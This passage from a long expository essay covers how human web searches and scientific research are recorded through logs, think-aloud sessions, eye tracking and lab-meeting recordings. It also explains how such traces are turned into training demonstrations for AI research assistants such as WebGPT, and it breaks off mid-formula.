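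The next step is to compare what people say with the log or with their eye movements. "I looked at two other sites first" is easy to confirm or refute, but a reason such as "I left because it felt unreliable" is not. Coders should mark each statement as supported, contradicted or impossible to check, and whoever collects the data should publish all three proportions. Even if only 3% of the checkable statements are false, the error rate among the reasons could be much higher.

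Researchers can test whether a searcher's stated criteria are complete by giving them to someone else and seeing whether that person would pick the same pages. Ericsson and Simon describe a similar experiment, in which people learned to sort items and wrote down their rules. A week later, they sorted the items again using only what they had written. Their new choices were closer to those of strangers using the same rules than to their own original choices, so they had evidently known more than they wrote down.

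The collector should mark every action that the searcher did not comment on, leave the comment blank, and check where these gaps fall. People tend to go quiet when a task becomes difficult, as well as when it is routine, so the gaps may include some of the hardest decisions in the session. If someone later fills a gap with a reason, or has a language model do it, the file should label that reason as an addition. Otherwise a model trained on the file would learn from the added reason as if it were the searcher's own thought.

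## Recording searches and page visits, and what can be inferred from them

People don't have to explain their actions in a browsing log, so it contains no made-up explanations. Whoever reads the log has to infer why a person searched, clicked or stopped, and can easily make up explanations too. But logs are cheap to collect and can cover millions of people, so it is worth knowing which inferences they support.

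### What a log contains

*SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension for laboratory studies and includes a few entries from one of its logs. The first records the words someone typed, "how solar panels work", and the time in milliseconds. An entry 0.94 seconds later shows that the words went to Google as a query. It also names two files, one with a copy of the results page and the other with the order of the results. An entry 0.78 seconds after that records a mouse movement of about two pixels. The extension also records clicks, scrolling, the text under the pointer, and the opening and closing of tabs.

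A search engine's own log is usually much less detailed. It records the query, the time and any clicks on the results, but little or nothing about what the person did next.

| Event in the log | Common inference | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| A query | The words describe what she wanted | She wanted something narrower and expected to find it by browsing |
| A click on a result | She judged it relevant | It was at the top |
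| Four minutes until the next event | She read the page | She was on the telephone |
| A return to the results | The page was useless | She had found what she needed |
| Nothing for half an hour | She had finished | She was at lunch |

*Query Logs Alone are not Enough* (Grimes, Tang and Russell, 2007) gives a real example of the first problem, from the panel that Google used to compare assigned tasks with people's own. One participant wanted news of the band Soul Asylum, including any tour dates in Minneapolis or elsewhere in the country. The only query in the log is the band's name, repeated. The participant spent much of the session on other websites, which a search engine's log would not have recorded. They were unhappy because most of the results were out of date, but nothing in the query suggests that recent information mattered.

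Goals can also change during a search. Another participant set out to learn about thyroid problems and finished by saying they were pleased with what they had learned about "hyperthyroid".

### Three ways of collecting logs

Grimes and colleagues compare three sources of data. The numbers of people are their rough estimates.

| | Field or laboratory study | Instrumented panel | Search-engine log |
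|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | A researcher watches people search | People install software that records them | The search engine stores queries and clicks |
| Number of people | About 50 | About 1,000 | Millions |
| Can researchers ask about goals? | Yes, and follow up on the answers | Yes, with questions fixed in advance | No |
| Time to get results | About a month | Two to four weeks | From immediately to about a week |

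In a field or laboratory study, the researcher can ask about something unexpected as soon as it happens. But being watched may lead people to choose searches that seem worthwhile or that they expect to succeed at. The researcher's presence can also affect how long they take. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) found in pilot sessions for a laboratory experiment that participants took longer when the researcher stayed in the room, so the researcher left during the main study.

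Panels record people on their own computers, but usually on only one computer per person. A long-running panel can also lose up to half its members, so researchers can restrict the analysis to people who stayed. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), for example, uses 45,386 American households that each visited at least four web pages in every month of the study. This prevents departures from looking like changes in behaviour, but it excludes people who left the panel or who rarely use a desktop computer.

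Search-engine logs cover the most people but miss everything done elsewhere. Grimes and colleagues cite an estimate that searching takes up only 20% of people's time online, so the logs leave out at least 80% of their online activity. The logs also make it hard to follow one person for long. Search engines usually recognise a returning browser by a cookie, a small file stored on the computer, and in one survey 40% of users said they deleted their cookies every week.

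These logs also don't record whether people were satisfied. Grimes and colleagues describe a study in which Fox and colleagues tried to predict satisfaction with a search session from what people did. Using behaviour alone, the model was right 60% of the time, only slightly better than the baseline of about 56%. Adding people's own ratings of individual results raised this to 74%. Even the 60% relied partly on how the session ended, which a search engine can't normally see without software on the person's computer. Newer models may do better, but researchers would still need to ask some people whether they were satisfied, to check the predictions.

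Search-engine logs capture a wider variety of queries than panels do. Grimes and colleagues drew 25 samples of 5,000 queries each from a pool of 362 million, and 96.5% of the distinct queries appeared in only one sample. A panel will therefore rarely record two people typing the same query. Developers would do best to use a search engine's log to learn what the public asks, but they need a panel or a laboratory study to learn what people do after asking.

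### One log, two accounts

Suppose someone wants to know when the railway station in a small town closed. This log is invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Query: aldersby station closed |
| 14:02:19 | Opens the first result, a railway enthusiast's website |
| 14:02:44 | Returns to the results |
| 14:02:51 | Opens the third result, the county archive |
| 14:07:20 | Query: aldersby station closed 1964 |
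| 14:07:31 | Opens the first result, a local newspaper's history column |
| 14:07:58 | Closes the window |

In one account, she is a careful researcher. The enthusiast gives no sources, so she leaves after 25 seconds. She reads the archive's page for four and a half minutes and finds a closure notice from 1964. She then searches for the date to see whether anyone disagrees. The newspaper gives the same year, and she stops.

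In the other account, she sees "1964" on the enthusiast's website and believes it. The archive's page is a long catalogue, and she has barely looked at it when the doorbell rings. Four minutes later she comes back and adds the date to her query, hoping to find a second source. The newspaper says 1965, and she gives up without knowing which date is right.

Both accounts fit every line of the log, but they differ on which source she trusted and whether she got an answer. If a developer hired a writer to add reasoning text to these steps, the writer could produce either version, and so could show a model either how to doubt an unsourced claim or how to accept it.

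A more detailed log would resolve some of these uncertainties. A saved copy of the newspaper's page would show which year it gives, and a record of scrolling on the archive's page at 14:05 would suggest that she was reading it. But if the enthusiast and the archive both give 1964, even saved copies of every page wouldn't show where she got the date. If she had been thinking aloud, a remark such as "1964, but how does he know?" might have shown which source she was using.

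### Clicks as judgements of relevance

A click on a search result may reflect the result's position in the list as well as the searcher's opinion of the page. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tested this by recording students' eye movements while they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more.

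The first result might simply have been better, so in a second round the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students. Separate judges, who didn't know which results the students had clicked, rated how promising each result looked. When students clicked on only one of the top two results, they chose the top one 15 times out of 16 if it was rated more promising than the second, and 10 times out of 17 if it was rated less promising. So quality influenced their choices, but so did *position bias*, the tendency to click on whatever is near the top. These clicks came from only five students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

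Other students saw the whole list in reverse order. They tended to click on less relevant results than the rest of the students did, apparently because they had worse results to choose from. A click therefore suggests that a result looked better than the others the person noticed, and the same page might get no clicks in a stronger list.

Joachims and colleagues suggest using clicks only to compare results. If someone clicks on the first, third and fifth results, we can infer that they preferred the third to the second, and the fifth to the second and fourth. We can infer very little from the click on the first, since they may have chosen it for its position. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges' about 81% of the time. The judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time, and agreement by chance would be 50%.

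The method assumes that people saw the results they skipped, which isn't always true. The eye tracker showed that students had looked at the second result only 53% of the time before clicking on the fourth. They probably never noticed some of the results they seemed to reject.

A log should therefore include each result's position as well as its address. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a demonstrator tends to choose government websites or simply clicks the first result.

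### Time on a page as reading

Joachims and colleagues cite two studies, one of news stories and one of general browsing, in which people spent longer on pages that interested or helped them. But Kelly and Belkin found that time on a page did not indicate relevance when people were searching for information, because it varied so much between people and tasks. A specialist may need ten seconds to find the right row in a table, while a beginner may spend five minutes on a useless page. A later study got better results by adjusting how long a visit had to last to count as useful, depending on the kind of task.

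Tabs cause a more basic error. Suppose someone opens three results in background tabs at 10:00:00, 10:00:02 and 10:00:04, reads the first until 10:05:00 without looking at the others, and then closes the window. An analyst who counts the time on each page as the gap before the next page opens or the window closes will conclude that the person spent two seconds on each of the first two pages and almost five minutes on the third.

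A logger that records switches between tabs avoids this mistake, and one that records scrolling can help show whether anyone was at the screen. Neither can distinguish someone reading the page from someone staring at it while thinking about something else.

### Pauses, and what people said they were doing

Analysts often divide a log into tasks by starting a new session whenever nothing happens for a fixed time, typically 30 minutes. Other studies have used 13, 26 or 90 minutes.

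Whatever length of pause is used to mark the end of a session, a session often contains more than one task. *Uncovering Task Based Behavioral Heterogeneities in Online Search Behavior*, by Mehrotra, Bhattacharya and Yilmaz, reports an average of 2.08 tasks per session across 190 million sessions from active users of an American search engine. In one example from the paper, someone searches for songs by Adele, a wedding venue and a video download within six minutes, then returns to the wedding search in a later session. Software sorted the queries into tasks, so the average depends on how accurate the sorting was.

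In *User Behaviour and Task Characteristics*, He and Yilmaz asked participants to label their own logs. The 23 participants in the five-day study were volunteers from a university campus who used a browser extension on their own laptops. Labelling a day's log usually took between 15 and 30 minutes, and participants could delete anything they didn't want to share. They named 289 tasks, not counting general activities such as email and social networking.

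People switched between tasks frequently. The typical task spanned eight separate stretches of activity, and the median stretch lasted 13 seconds. The median task took ten and a half minutes in total. A search engine's log would have missed the 41% of tasks that involved no query.

He and Yilmaz then checked how well pauses between queries matched the points where people had changed task. They measured *precision*, the proportion of inferred boundaries that are real, and *recall*, the proportion of real boundaries that the method finds. The F1 score combines the two and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The best F1 score was 0.59, with a cut-off of five minutes.

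That test counted only changes of task from one query to the next. When the researchers included changes that happened during browsing, recall fell below 0.02. This is a serious problem for logs that contain only queries, but it doesn't show that pauses are useless in a full browsing log, because the method didn't measure pauses between other events. Some of those events helped indicate whether a person was starting a new task. When people typed a web address directly, they were starting one about 60% of the time, whereas 90% of clicks on links came in the middle of a task.

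The labelled logs have limits too. The participants were all under 35, and five of them did about half their searching on phones or tablets, which the extension didn't cover. Participants could delete entries, so the logs probably omit some embarrassing searches. The labels show which task a page visit belonged to, but not why the person made it. An entry marked "plan a holiday" could still have two explanations as different as those in the railway station example.

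For a developer, labelling seems well worth half an hour a day. If the developer cuts the log at long pauses instead, one demonstration may jump from a wedding venue to a video download, and a model trained on it will learn that jump as a sensible next step. Another may begin halfway through a task, without the earlier pages that explain what the person does next.

### What logs do better than talk

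Logging doesn't require people to speak, so it can't change their work in the ways that thinking aloud and explaining can. People who install logging software may still behave differently because they know they are being recorded, but a search engine's ordinary log involves no observer or assigned task. It is probably the closest we have to a record of how people search outside a study.

Logs also record behavior that people would be unlikely to mention. Dumais and colleagues point out that early search logs revealed how common searches for pornography were. Later logs showed that people often repeat their own queries, which a laboratory study would probably never capture. Someone asked how they do research is unlikely to say that they look up the same thing every few weeks because they forget the answer.

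Large logs make rare behaviour measurable. If one person in 100 clicks on a certain kind of link, a laboratory study with 50 people might not include a single example, but a log of a million people would contain about 10,000. Random errors, such as stray clicks, largely cancel out in a sample that size, but a bias that users share, such as favouring the first result, does not.

Even a clear pattern may need an explanation from the people involved. In one study that Dumais and colleagues describe, the logs of an office communication system showed that people were more likely to answer the phone when their status said they were busy. The researchers couldn't explain this until they ran a survey and found that people assumed a call must be important if the caller had seen they were busy and rung anyway instead of sending an email.

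### AI answers on the results page

In 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on many of its results pages. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) examined browsing by a panel of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

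"Ended" covers anyone who left the browser for five seconds or more, even someone who switched to another program to write down the answer. Pew Research Center also had no copies of the pages people had seen, so it ran the searches again in April to find out which ones produced a summary. As *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) acknowledges, summaries can change over time, so some visits may be in the wrong group.

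Summaries also appear more often for some kinds of query, such as questions. The difference in clicks remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for this, but an experiment is better evidence. In Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), people installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to other websites on average, against 0.61 for those who couldn't. Of these searches, 72% led to no such click with the summary and 54% without it. On searches that didn't trigger a summary, the two groups behaved alike.

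This experiment used logs and random assignment to show that summaries cause people to click less, so Grimes and colleagues went too far when they wrote that logs can only ever reveal correlations. The experiment doesn't show whether the people who didn't click believed the summary.

Allawati and colleagues tracked the eyes of 36 people as they looked at results pages with a summary at the top. On average, people spent 27 seconds per page looking at the summary and 15 seconds on the ordinary results. A log of queries and clicks would show only a gap while they read the summary. The researchers chose the queries and removed the links from the summaries, so people may divide their attention differently at home.

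Summaries may also change what a click means, because a person who opens a page after reading one may already have an answer and be looking for confirmation. Eight of the participants mentioned needing to check what the AI had written, and some said they used the ordinary results to do so. If the log leaves out the summary, a model will be trained on a record of someone opening one page, glancing at it and stopping, without the text they were checking. SearchLog saves the summary's text for this reason.

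### Chat assistants

Research done inside a chat assistant is harder to capture. In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) used a panel in the United States and Britain whose software recorded people's searches, page visits, and the times when they sent prompts to assistants such as ChatGPT and received replies. On average, 34% of a person's sessions with an assistant included no search or visit to another website. When the same people used a search engine without an assistant, about 20% of their sessions included no visit to another site.

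People also usually visited other websites after a search, but more often before using an assistant. They may have read several pages and then asked the assistant to explain or compare them, but the researchers can't confirm this because they kept only the times and lengths of messages.

Iannelli and Ai warn that a session without web pages doesn't necessarily mean the assistant answered the question. The person may have given up, or carried on in a phone app that the software couldn't see. The researchers ended a session after 30 minutes of inactivity, and a different cut-off would change the proportion of sessions without web pages.

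If the recording leaves out a conversation with an assistant, the demonstrator can look more knowledgeable than they are. For example, the log might show them typing the right technical term on the first try when the assistant had just supplied it. Checking something on a phone that isn't recorded can have the same effect.

SearchLog doesn't yet record conversations with chat assistants, though He and colleagues plan to add this. Until a logger can record them, a collector could ask demonstrators to use an assistant only on the recorded computer and to save each conversation with timestamps. Forbidding assistants would simplify the log, but it would no longer show how people work if they normally use one.

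## What traces have shown about how skilled researchers work

The most informative studies of skilled researchers log what they do and also record what they say, which can show why they do it. One such study found that professional fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar website mainly by leaving it to see what others say about it. Few of the historians in the study did this, although all had doctorates.

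### Fact-checkers, historians and students

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) asked 10 fact-checkers, 10 academic historians and 25 first-year Stanford students to judge live websites. Participants thought aloud while software recorded the screen. The six tasks took about 45 minutes, and the paper describes three of them in detail.

- **Bullying:** Participants compared articles from two organisations of American children's doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred, and broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.
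- **Minimum wage:** They judged minimumwage.com, whose "About" page names a research institute as its owner. Neither the site nor the institute discloses that a public relations firm for the restaurant and hotel industries is behind both.
- **Lawsuit:** They searched for whoever had paid the legal costs of nine pupils who sued California over job protection for teachers. The answer was a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

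| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for judging the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Mean time before leaving the College's article | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Mean time to find the institute | 51 seconds | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Traced the site to the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Mean time to name the lawsuit's backer | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
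| Score for that answer (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

All ten fact-checkers considered the Academy more reliable than the College, while 15 of the 25 students preferred the College and five historians wouldn't commit to either. Some of the times understate the differences between the groups. The averages leave out two historians and nine students who never left the College's article, and anyone who hadn't found the institute within five minutes got a hint that someone else was paying for the site.

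The fact-checkers opened new tabs alongside the first one, a method Wineburg and McGrew call *lateral reading*. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name and reading about the split. When he came back to the article, he noticed a phrase about not singling out any group and recognised it as a way of opposing help for gay pupils. He said he would never have known that from the article alone.

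The 32 seconds, however, is only how long fact-checkers took to leave the article. Reaching an independent source took some of them longer, because at least two went first to the College's own "About" page. On the lawsuit, fact-checkers were the slowest group, partly because they read through the search results before clicking on any and then checked the answer in a second source.

Seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the bottom of the College's article, and several treated them as a reason to trust it. This is more surprising because earlier research had found that historians reading paper documents pay close attention to who wrote them and why. In an interview, the historians would probably have said they do the same. On the lawsuit, one historian went straight to the primary source, as historians learn to do, and spent nearly three minutes on a court document that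 never mentioned the backer. A doctorate seems to be weak evidence that someone can judge a website, so anyone hiring people to demonstrate web research should test them on live sites.

The main weakness of this study is its sampling, more of websites than of people. All ten fact-checkers looked into who was behind the two medical sites before judging them, compared with three of the ten historians. If profession made no difference, a split that uneven would occur only about three times in 1,000. But minimumwage.com and the College's site both look more neutral than they are, and looking elsewhere helps most on such sites. Reading the page might work just as well on a site that is what it appears to be.

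Reactivity is a smaller concern. The researchers reminded everyone before each task that they could open new tabs, which may have led the fact-checkers to do so more than usual. But the historians heard the same reminder, so the reminder can't explain why so few of them looked elsewhere. The screen recording shows where people went and when, but not why.

### Searching for an idea and for an experiment

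Researchers also have to come up with explanations and test them. In *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, Dunbar and Klahr (1988) describe how they studied this with BigTrak, a programmable toy tank. Twenty students who knew some programming learned to use every key except one, marked RPT, and then had up to 45 minutes to find out what that key did. They thought aloud while a camera recorded every key they pressed.

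The key takes a number, N, and repeats the last N instructions once. But 17 of the 20 students began by assuming that N was the number of repetitions. Some experiments could have corrected them and others could not:

| Idea about the key | What "forward 1, RPT 1" adds | What "forward 1, fire 1, right 15, RPT 2" adds |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last instruction N times | One move forward | Two right turns |
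| Repeats the whole program N times | One move forward | The whole sequence, twice |
| Repeats the last N instructions once (correct) | One move forward | One shot and one right turn |

The obvious program to try first gives a result that fits all three ideas, so it cannot distinguish between them. Klahr and Dunbar therefore describe discovery as two linked searches, one through possible explanations and one through possible experiments. Experimental results suggest new explanations, and the current explanation suggests what to try next.

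Nineteen of the 20 students found the rule, after 20 minutes and 18 programs on average. Thirteen students, whom the researchers called Experimenters, eventually stopped proposing explanations and varied their programs until one result revealed the rule. The other seven, called Theorists, worked out from earlier results that the length of the repeated part must vary, and thought of the right kind of rule without such a clear result.

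This distinction relies partly on treating silence as the absence of a hypothesis. Students stated no hypothesis during 28% of their experiments, but they may have had one in mind. Their key presses give some independent support for the distinction, because Experimenters tried more combinations of N and program length than Theorists did.

A second study tested whether people could find the rule by thought alone. Before using the key, ten new students had to list every way it might work, and five of them included the right one. All ten then confirmed the rule, taking about six minutes on average. Students in the first study had to state one hypothesis before they began, and asking them for several might have made more of them look like Theorists.

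The sample is a bigger problem, because the participants were students using a toy that responded at once, never malfunctioned and had one correct answer. Working scientists also have to decide what kind of experiment to run and how to represent the data. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) adds a search for each.

### A year of laboratory meetings

In *How scientists think*, Dunbar describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories to see how scientists reason about their own problems. He spent the first months looking for the moments when new ideas appeared, and found that many came up at the weekly meeting, where one member presents results and the others question them. He recorded these meetings and interviewed the presenter before and after.

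He and a student, Lisa Baker, analysed what happened to unexpected results in four meetings of one laboratory. *How Scientists Reason* (Baker, 1994) describes the disagreement behind this work. Many experiments had found that people ignore evidence against their hypotheses, but other research had found that they focus on surprises.

The four meetings covered six experiments with a total of 70 conditions. Of the results, 22 were as expected, 18 were unexpected, and 30 came from exploratory tests for which the scientist had made no prediction. Predictions therefore failed 45% of the time. Unexpected results led to 176 exchanges with colleagues, or about ten each, while expected results led to about one each. Ten of the unexpected results contradicted the scientist's hypothesis, and eight of those ten led to a new hypothesis.

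In a further analysis, Dunbar found that scientists ignored unexpected results early in a project if these conflicted only with an assumption made to get the experiment working. They paid attention if the result conflicted with a central belief of the field or came late in the project.

Dunbar and Baker chose this laboratory because it had produced many expected and unexpected results, so the 45% is not an estimate for science in general. Times Higher Education later reported that more than half of the experiments in Dunbar's recordings had unexpected results. That figure counts whole experiments, and an experiment with a dozen conditions has a dozen chances to produce an unexpected result.

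One meeting led to a discovery. A researcher had expected the immune cells that cause a heart disease to go to the heart, and those that cause a joint disease to go to the joints, but he found both kinds in both places. Everyone had assumed that one mechanism both brought the cells to an organ and started the disease there. The head of the laboratory asked increasingly specific questions, and the group worked out that there must be two mechanisms.

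Dunbar asked the researcher how the discovery had come about, first a week afterwards and then after one, three and nine months. The researcher never recalled the analogies that colleagues had suggested at the meeting, or that the group had done the reasoning together. He is only one person, but Dunbar reports that other scientists rarely remembered such analogies either. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and all but two were to other biology, such as a similar gene in another organism. Famous stories of scientists inspired by analogies to distant subjects, like the solar system as a model of the atom, may therefore describe how they explained an idea afterwards.

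In a meeting, unlike a think-aloud session, people are talking to colleagues and often to their boss. A junior scientist might keep a doubt to herself, so the main risk is that the recording misses some of what people were thinking. But when a colleague makes a suggestion and the group adopts it, their words are part of the reasoning, not a report of it. Dunbar believed that recording the meetings didn't affect them, though he had no unrecorded meetings for comparison. The interviews, grant proposals and draft papers he collected help show what changed after a meeting, but they can't confirm the steps that people forgot.

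### Krebs's notebooks turned into a program

In *Hans Krebs*, the historian Frederic Holmes reconstructed Krebs's work in the early 1930s on how the body makes urea and breaks down amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Nobody recorded Krebs as he worked, so Holmes used a complete set of his key notebooks and five years of interviews with him.

Kulkarni and Simon used this history to write KEKADA, a program that chooses experiments. As Kulkarni and Simon (1990) explain in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, it predicts each result before the user types in the real one. If a reaction should produce between 2 and 10 units of urea and produces 20, the program drops what it was doing and investigates. One of its runs went as follows:

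1. The user tells it that ornithine, an amino acid, unexpectedly produces ammonia in slices of kidney.
2. It tests other amino acids, finds that they do the same, and concludes that the effect is general.
3. Glutamic acid yields less of another product than the program predicted. It tries adding arsenite, which blocks some reactions, and the amount of ammonia unexpectedly rises.
4. It considers whether something had been using up the ammonia, combines glutamic acid with ammonia, and gets glutamine, as Krebs had in 1933.

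The program KEKADA has 43 rules of thumb, 28 of which are not specific to any science. It rediscovered the urea cycle and two older results from chemistry and physics. Its rules are therefore enough to reach those results, but Krebs may have used others to discover the urea cycle, since a program with different rules might follow the same path.

The most serious fault here is in how research records were converted into rules for the program, KEKADA. Kulkarni and Simon took the rules from records of work whose outcome they already knew, and they gave the program its first surprise. All the cases are also successes. Pursuing every surprise looks like an excellent policy when the examples are discoveries that began with one, but the scientists Dunbar recorded ignored some of theirs. Notebooks from failed projects would show how often a surprise is just a contaminated sample. Kulkarni and Simon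 accept that KEKADA, as it stood, would not make a good experimental scientist.

The notebooks record experiments better than they record the reasons for them. The interviews are a second source, but they took place decades later, and Dunbar's researcher had forgotten the important steps within a week.

### Medawar's complaint about scientific papers

The biologist Peter Medawar asked in a 1963 radio talk whether the scientific paper is a fraud. He objected to the standard order of a paper, not to the truth of its results. Putting methods and results first and discussion last implies that scientists gather facts with an open mind and only then see what they mean. He argued that they begin with an expectation, which determines what they look for and which facts they consider relevant. He proposed putting the discussion first.

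The recordings support part of this. They include the analogies, the colleagues' corrections and the wrong first guesses, which finished papers tend to leave out. Dunbar found that meetings gave a fuller account of how ideas developed than papers, interviews or laboratory books did, but he gives no figures for the comparison with papers. A direct test would compare recordings of a project with the resulting paper, step by step.

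Medawar's own account, that researchers start with a hypothesis, fits the recordings less well. Scientists had no prediction for 30 of the 70 conditions that Dunbar and Baker examined, and many of the BigTrak students found the rule by trying things out. Medawar could reply that people who make no prediction still have some idea of which experiments are worth running, which is probably true but is a much weaker claim.

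Papers also have a different purpose. Their readers usually want to know whether a result is right and how to repeat it, and the order Medawar disliked suits them quite well. That order misleads people who treat a paper as a record of how the research was done, as a developer might when looking for examples of scientific reasoning.

### What the recordings still leave out

Most research takes longer than any of these recordings. The fact-checkers' tasks took minutes, and one of the projects Dunbar followed made little progress in the year he observed it. Dated notebooks can show that a scientist left a problem for three weeks, but not whether she thought about it during that time, and having her think aloud for that long isn't feasible.

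Continuous recording would fill some of these gaps. The essay *Recording the Lab* proposes recording a research group's meetings, chat messages, whiteboards and drafts, and having a language model label every analogy, hypothesis and contradiction. Researchers would also answer questions about how they reached an idea, and the investigators would check those answers against the transcript. This would extend Dunbar's memory test from a few people to many. The essay puts the cost of recording at zero, but people would still have to label some material by hand to check the model. The essay also warns that constant recording could make people afraid to say something wrong.

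A 2025 METR study found that AI tools slowed software developers down. METR labelled more than 100 hours of screen recordings, which showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output.

The traces also don't capture good judgement about which problems to work on. Dunbar attributes the success of his four laboratories largely to their leaders' willingness to take on difficult, risky topics. He may be right, but he chose laboratories whose leaders were already famous, so he had no comparison with people who took similar risks and failed. He also followed projects that had just started or were about to, so the leaders had usually chosen them before he began recording. In the fact-checking and BigTrak studies, the investigators set the problem. Capturing this judgement would require recording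 discussions of the projects that people decided against.

Experts also have knowledge they can't put into words, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called *tacit knowledge*. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found none that had succeeded using written instructions alone. The laboratories needed contact with someone who had already built one. Similarly, KEKADA can call for an experiment on slices of liver but has no instructions for cutting them.

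This may matter less for web research, because most of what the expert responds to is on the screen. Someone who can't explain why a page looks wrong will still leave it, and a model could learn from many examples of this if the record includes the pages. Prior knowledge is harder to capture. In the lawsuit task, one fact-checker spent nearly 20 seconds reading the search results, passed over five of them, and opened Wikipedia and three news reports. The recording doesn't show how she had learned which names to trust, but if it includes the whole results page, others can at least compare the sources she opened with those she rejected.

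## Turning traces into demonstrations for an AI research assistant

Before a recording of someone doing research can train a model, a developer has to cut it into steps and decide what the model will see and what it must predict at each step. These choices can introduce faults that weren't in the recording. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) is far weaker than today's research assistants, but it has the best-documented process for collecting and converting demonstrations.

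### A browser made of text

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues built a browser so that GPT-3, a language model that could read only text, could answer questions by searching the web. The browser reduces each page to plain text and replaces pictures with written descriptions. At each step the model receives the question, the passages it has saved, its past actions, part of the current page and the number of actions left, and it replies with one command.

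| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click | Follows a link |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where a phrase appears |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| Scroll, Top, Back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| End | Stops browsing to write an answer, or rejects the question as nonsense or controversial |

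The model has to save at least one quotation, because it writes its answer from only the question and the saved quotations. The quotations also let the people who judge the answers check whether a claim has support without researching the question themselves.

Most of the questions came from Explain Like I'm Five, a forum on Reddit where people ask for simple explanations. To stop the model from copying existing answers, the researchers removed all links to Reddit and to Quora, another question-and-answer site. They also blocked any page that had ten words in a row in common with the question or with the forum's answer, and showed an error message instead.

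### Who made the demonstrations

GPT-3 hadn't been trained on these commands, so contractors demonstrated them in a version of the browser with buttons and a normal layout. They produced 6,209 demonstrations, 92% of them for questions from the Reddit forum. At about 15 minutes each, the demonstrations took roughly 1,550 hours.

OpenAI used 56 contractors for all its labelling, including demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of answers. Most had a degree, and all had passed a paid trial. They were paid by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing. But five of them supplied about half of the data. If they also made about half of the demonstrations, each produced about 620 on average, and half of the examples the model imitated reflected the habits of five people.

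The researchers also asked contractors whether they had found any shortcuts. That is a good question to ask demonstrators, but the paper reports only the contractors' ratings of the job, such as whether they found it repetitive.

Nobody asked the contractors to think aloud or explain themselves, so the demonstrations contain no invented reasons, and talking can't have changed the work. The faults in the demonstrations come from the setting, the interface and the instructions.

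The contractors were answering strangers' questions for money, so they may have stopped sooner than someone who wanted the answer. The browser had no tabs, which would have hampered the professional fact-checkers who opened new ones to investigate a website. A contractor could go back and search for the name of the organisation behind a site, but she couldn't keep both pages open. Because the instructions asked for answers supported by trustworthy references, she also had a reason to prefer a page with a quotable sentence to one that explained the subject better.

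### What the model saw and what the person saw

In one of the paper's examples, a person wants to train the local crows to bring gifts. The demonstrator searches for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", opens a page about crows on a birdwatching site, saves a passage and goes back to the results. The model then receives the question, the saved passage, those four actions and the list of results, and has to predict what the demonstrator did next.

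The model has no memory from one step to the next, so the researchers gave it a list of past actions, which they didn't show to the contractors. A demonstrator remembers what she read on the page she has just left, but the list records only that she opened it. Suppose the page mentioned that crows like peanuts, and her next query was "best peanuts for crows". Unless she had quoted that sentence, the model's input would not show why she searched for peanuts, and the model could only learn to guess.

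Her final answer can cause the same problem. If she includes something she read but didn't quote, the model learns to make claims that its saved passages don't support.

The researchers also merged repeated scrolls. Contractors could scroll only one step at a time, whereas the model could scroll up to three steps with one command. Merging reduces the number of actions, but because the text also omits times, someone who reads every paragraph and someone who skims to the bottom can produce the same demonstration.

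A trace doesn't show why someone left a page, though a passage saved beforehand suggests that the page was useful. A model may still learn which kinds of page people tend to leave, because its input includes the text of the page. But a developer can't tell from the demonstrations whether the model has learned to avoid unreliable pages or merely dull ones.

### What imitation achieved

Behaviour cloning on the demonstrations was the first stage of training. Contractors also compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used about 16,000 of these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores an answer by predicting how much people will like it. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score.

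People preferred these selected answers to those from cloning alone 68% of the time. They preferred the selected answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Nakano and colleagues think imitation alone would probably not have taken the model past 50% against the contractors, though it might have if the model made fewer slips than they did.

The 56% doesn't show that the model was better at research than the contractors. The judges compared finished answers and their references, and nobody rated the searches. The model also had 64 attempts at each question, while the contractor had one.

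Collecting more demonstrations helped only a little. Each time the researchers doubled the number, the reward score rose by about 0.13. A difference in score corresponds to a preference through the formula

preference = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference)),

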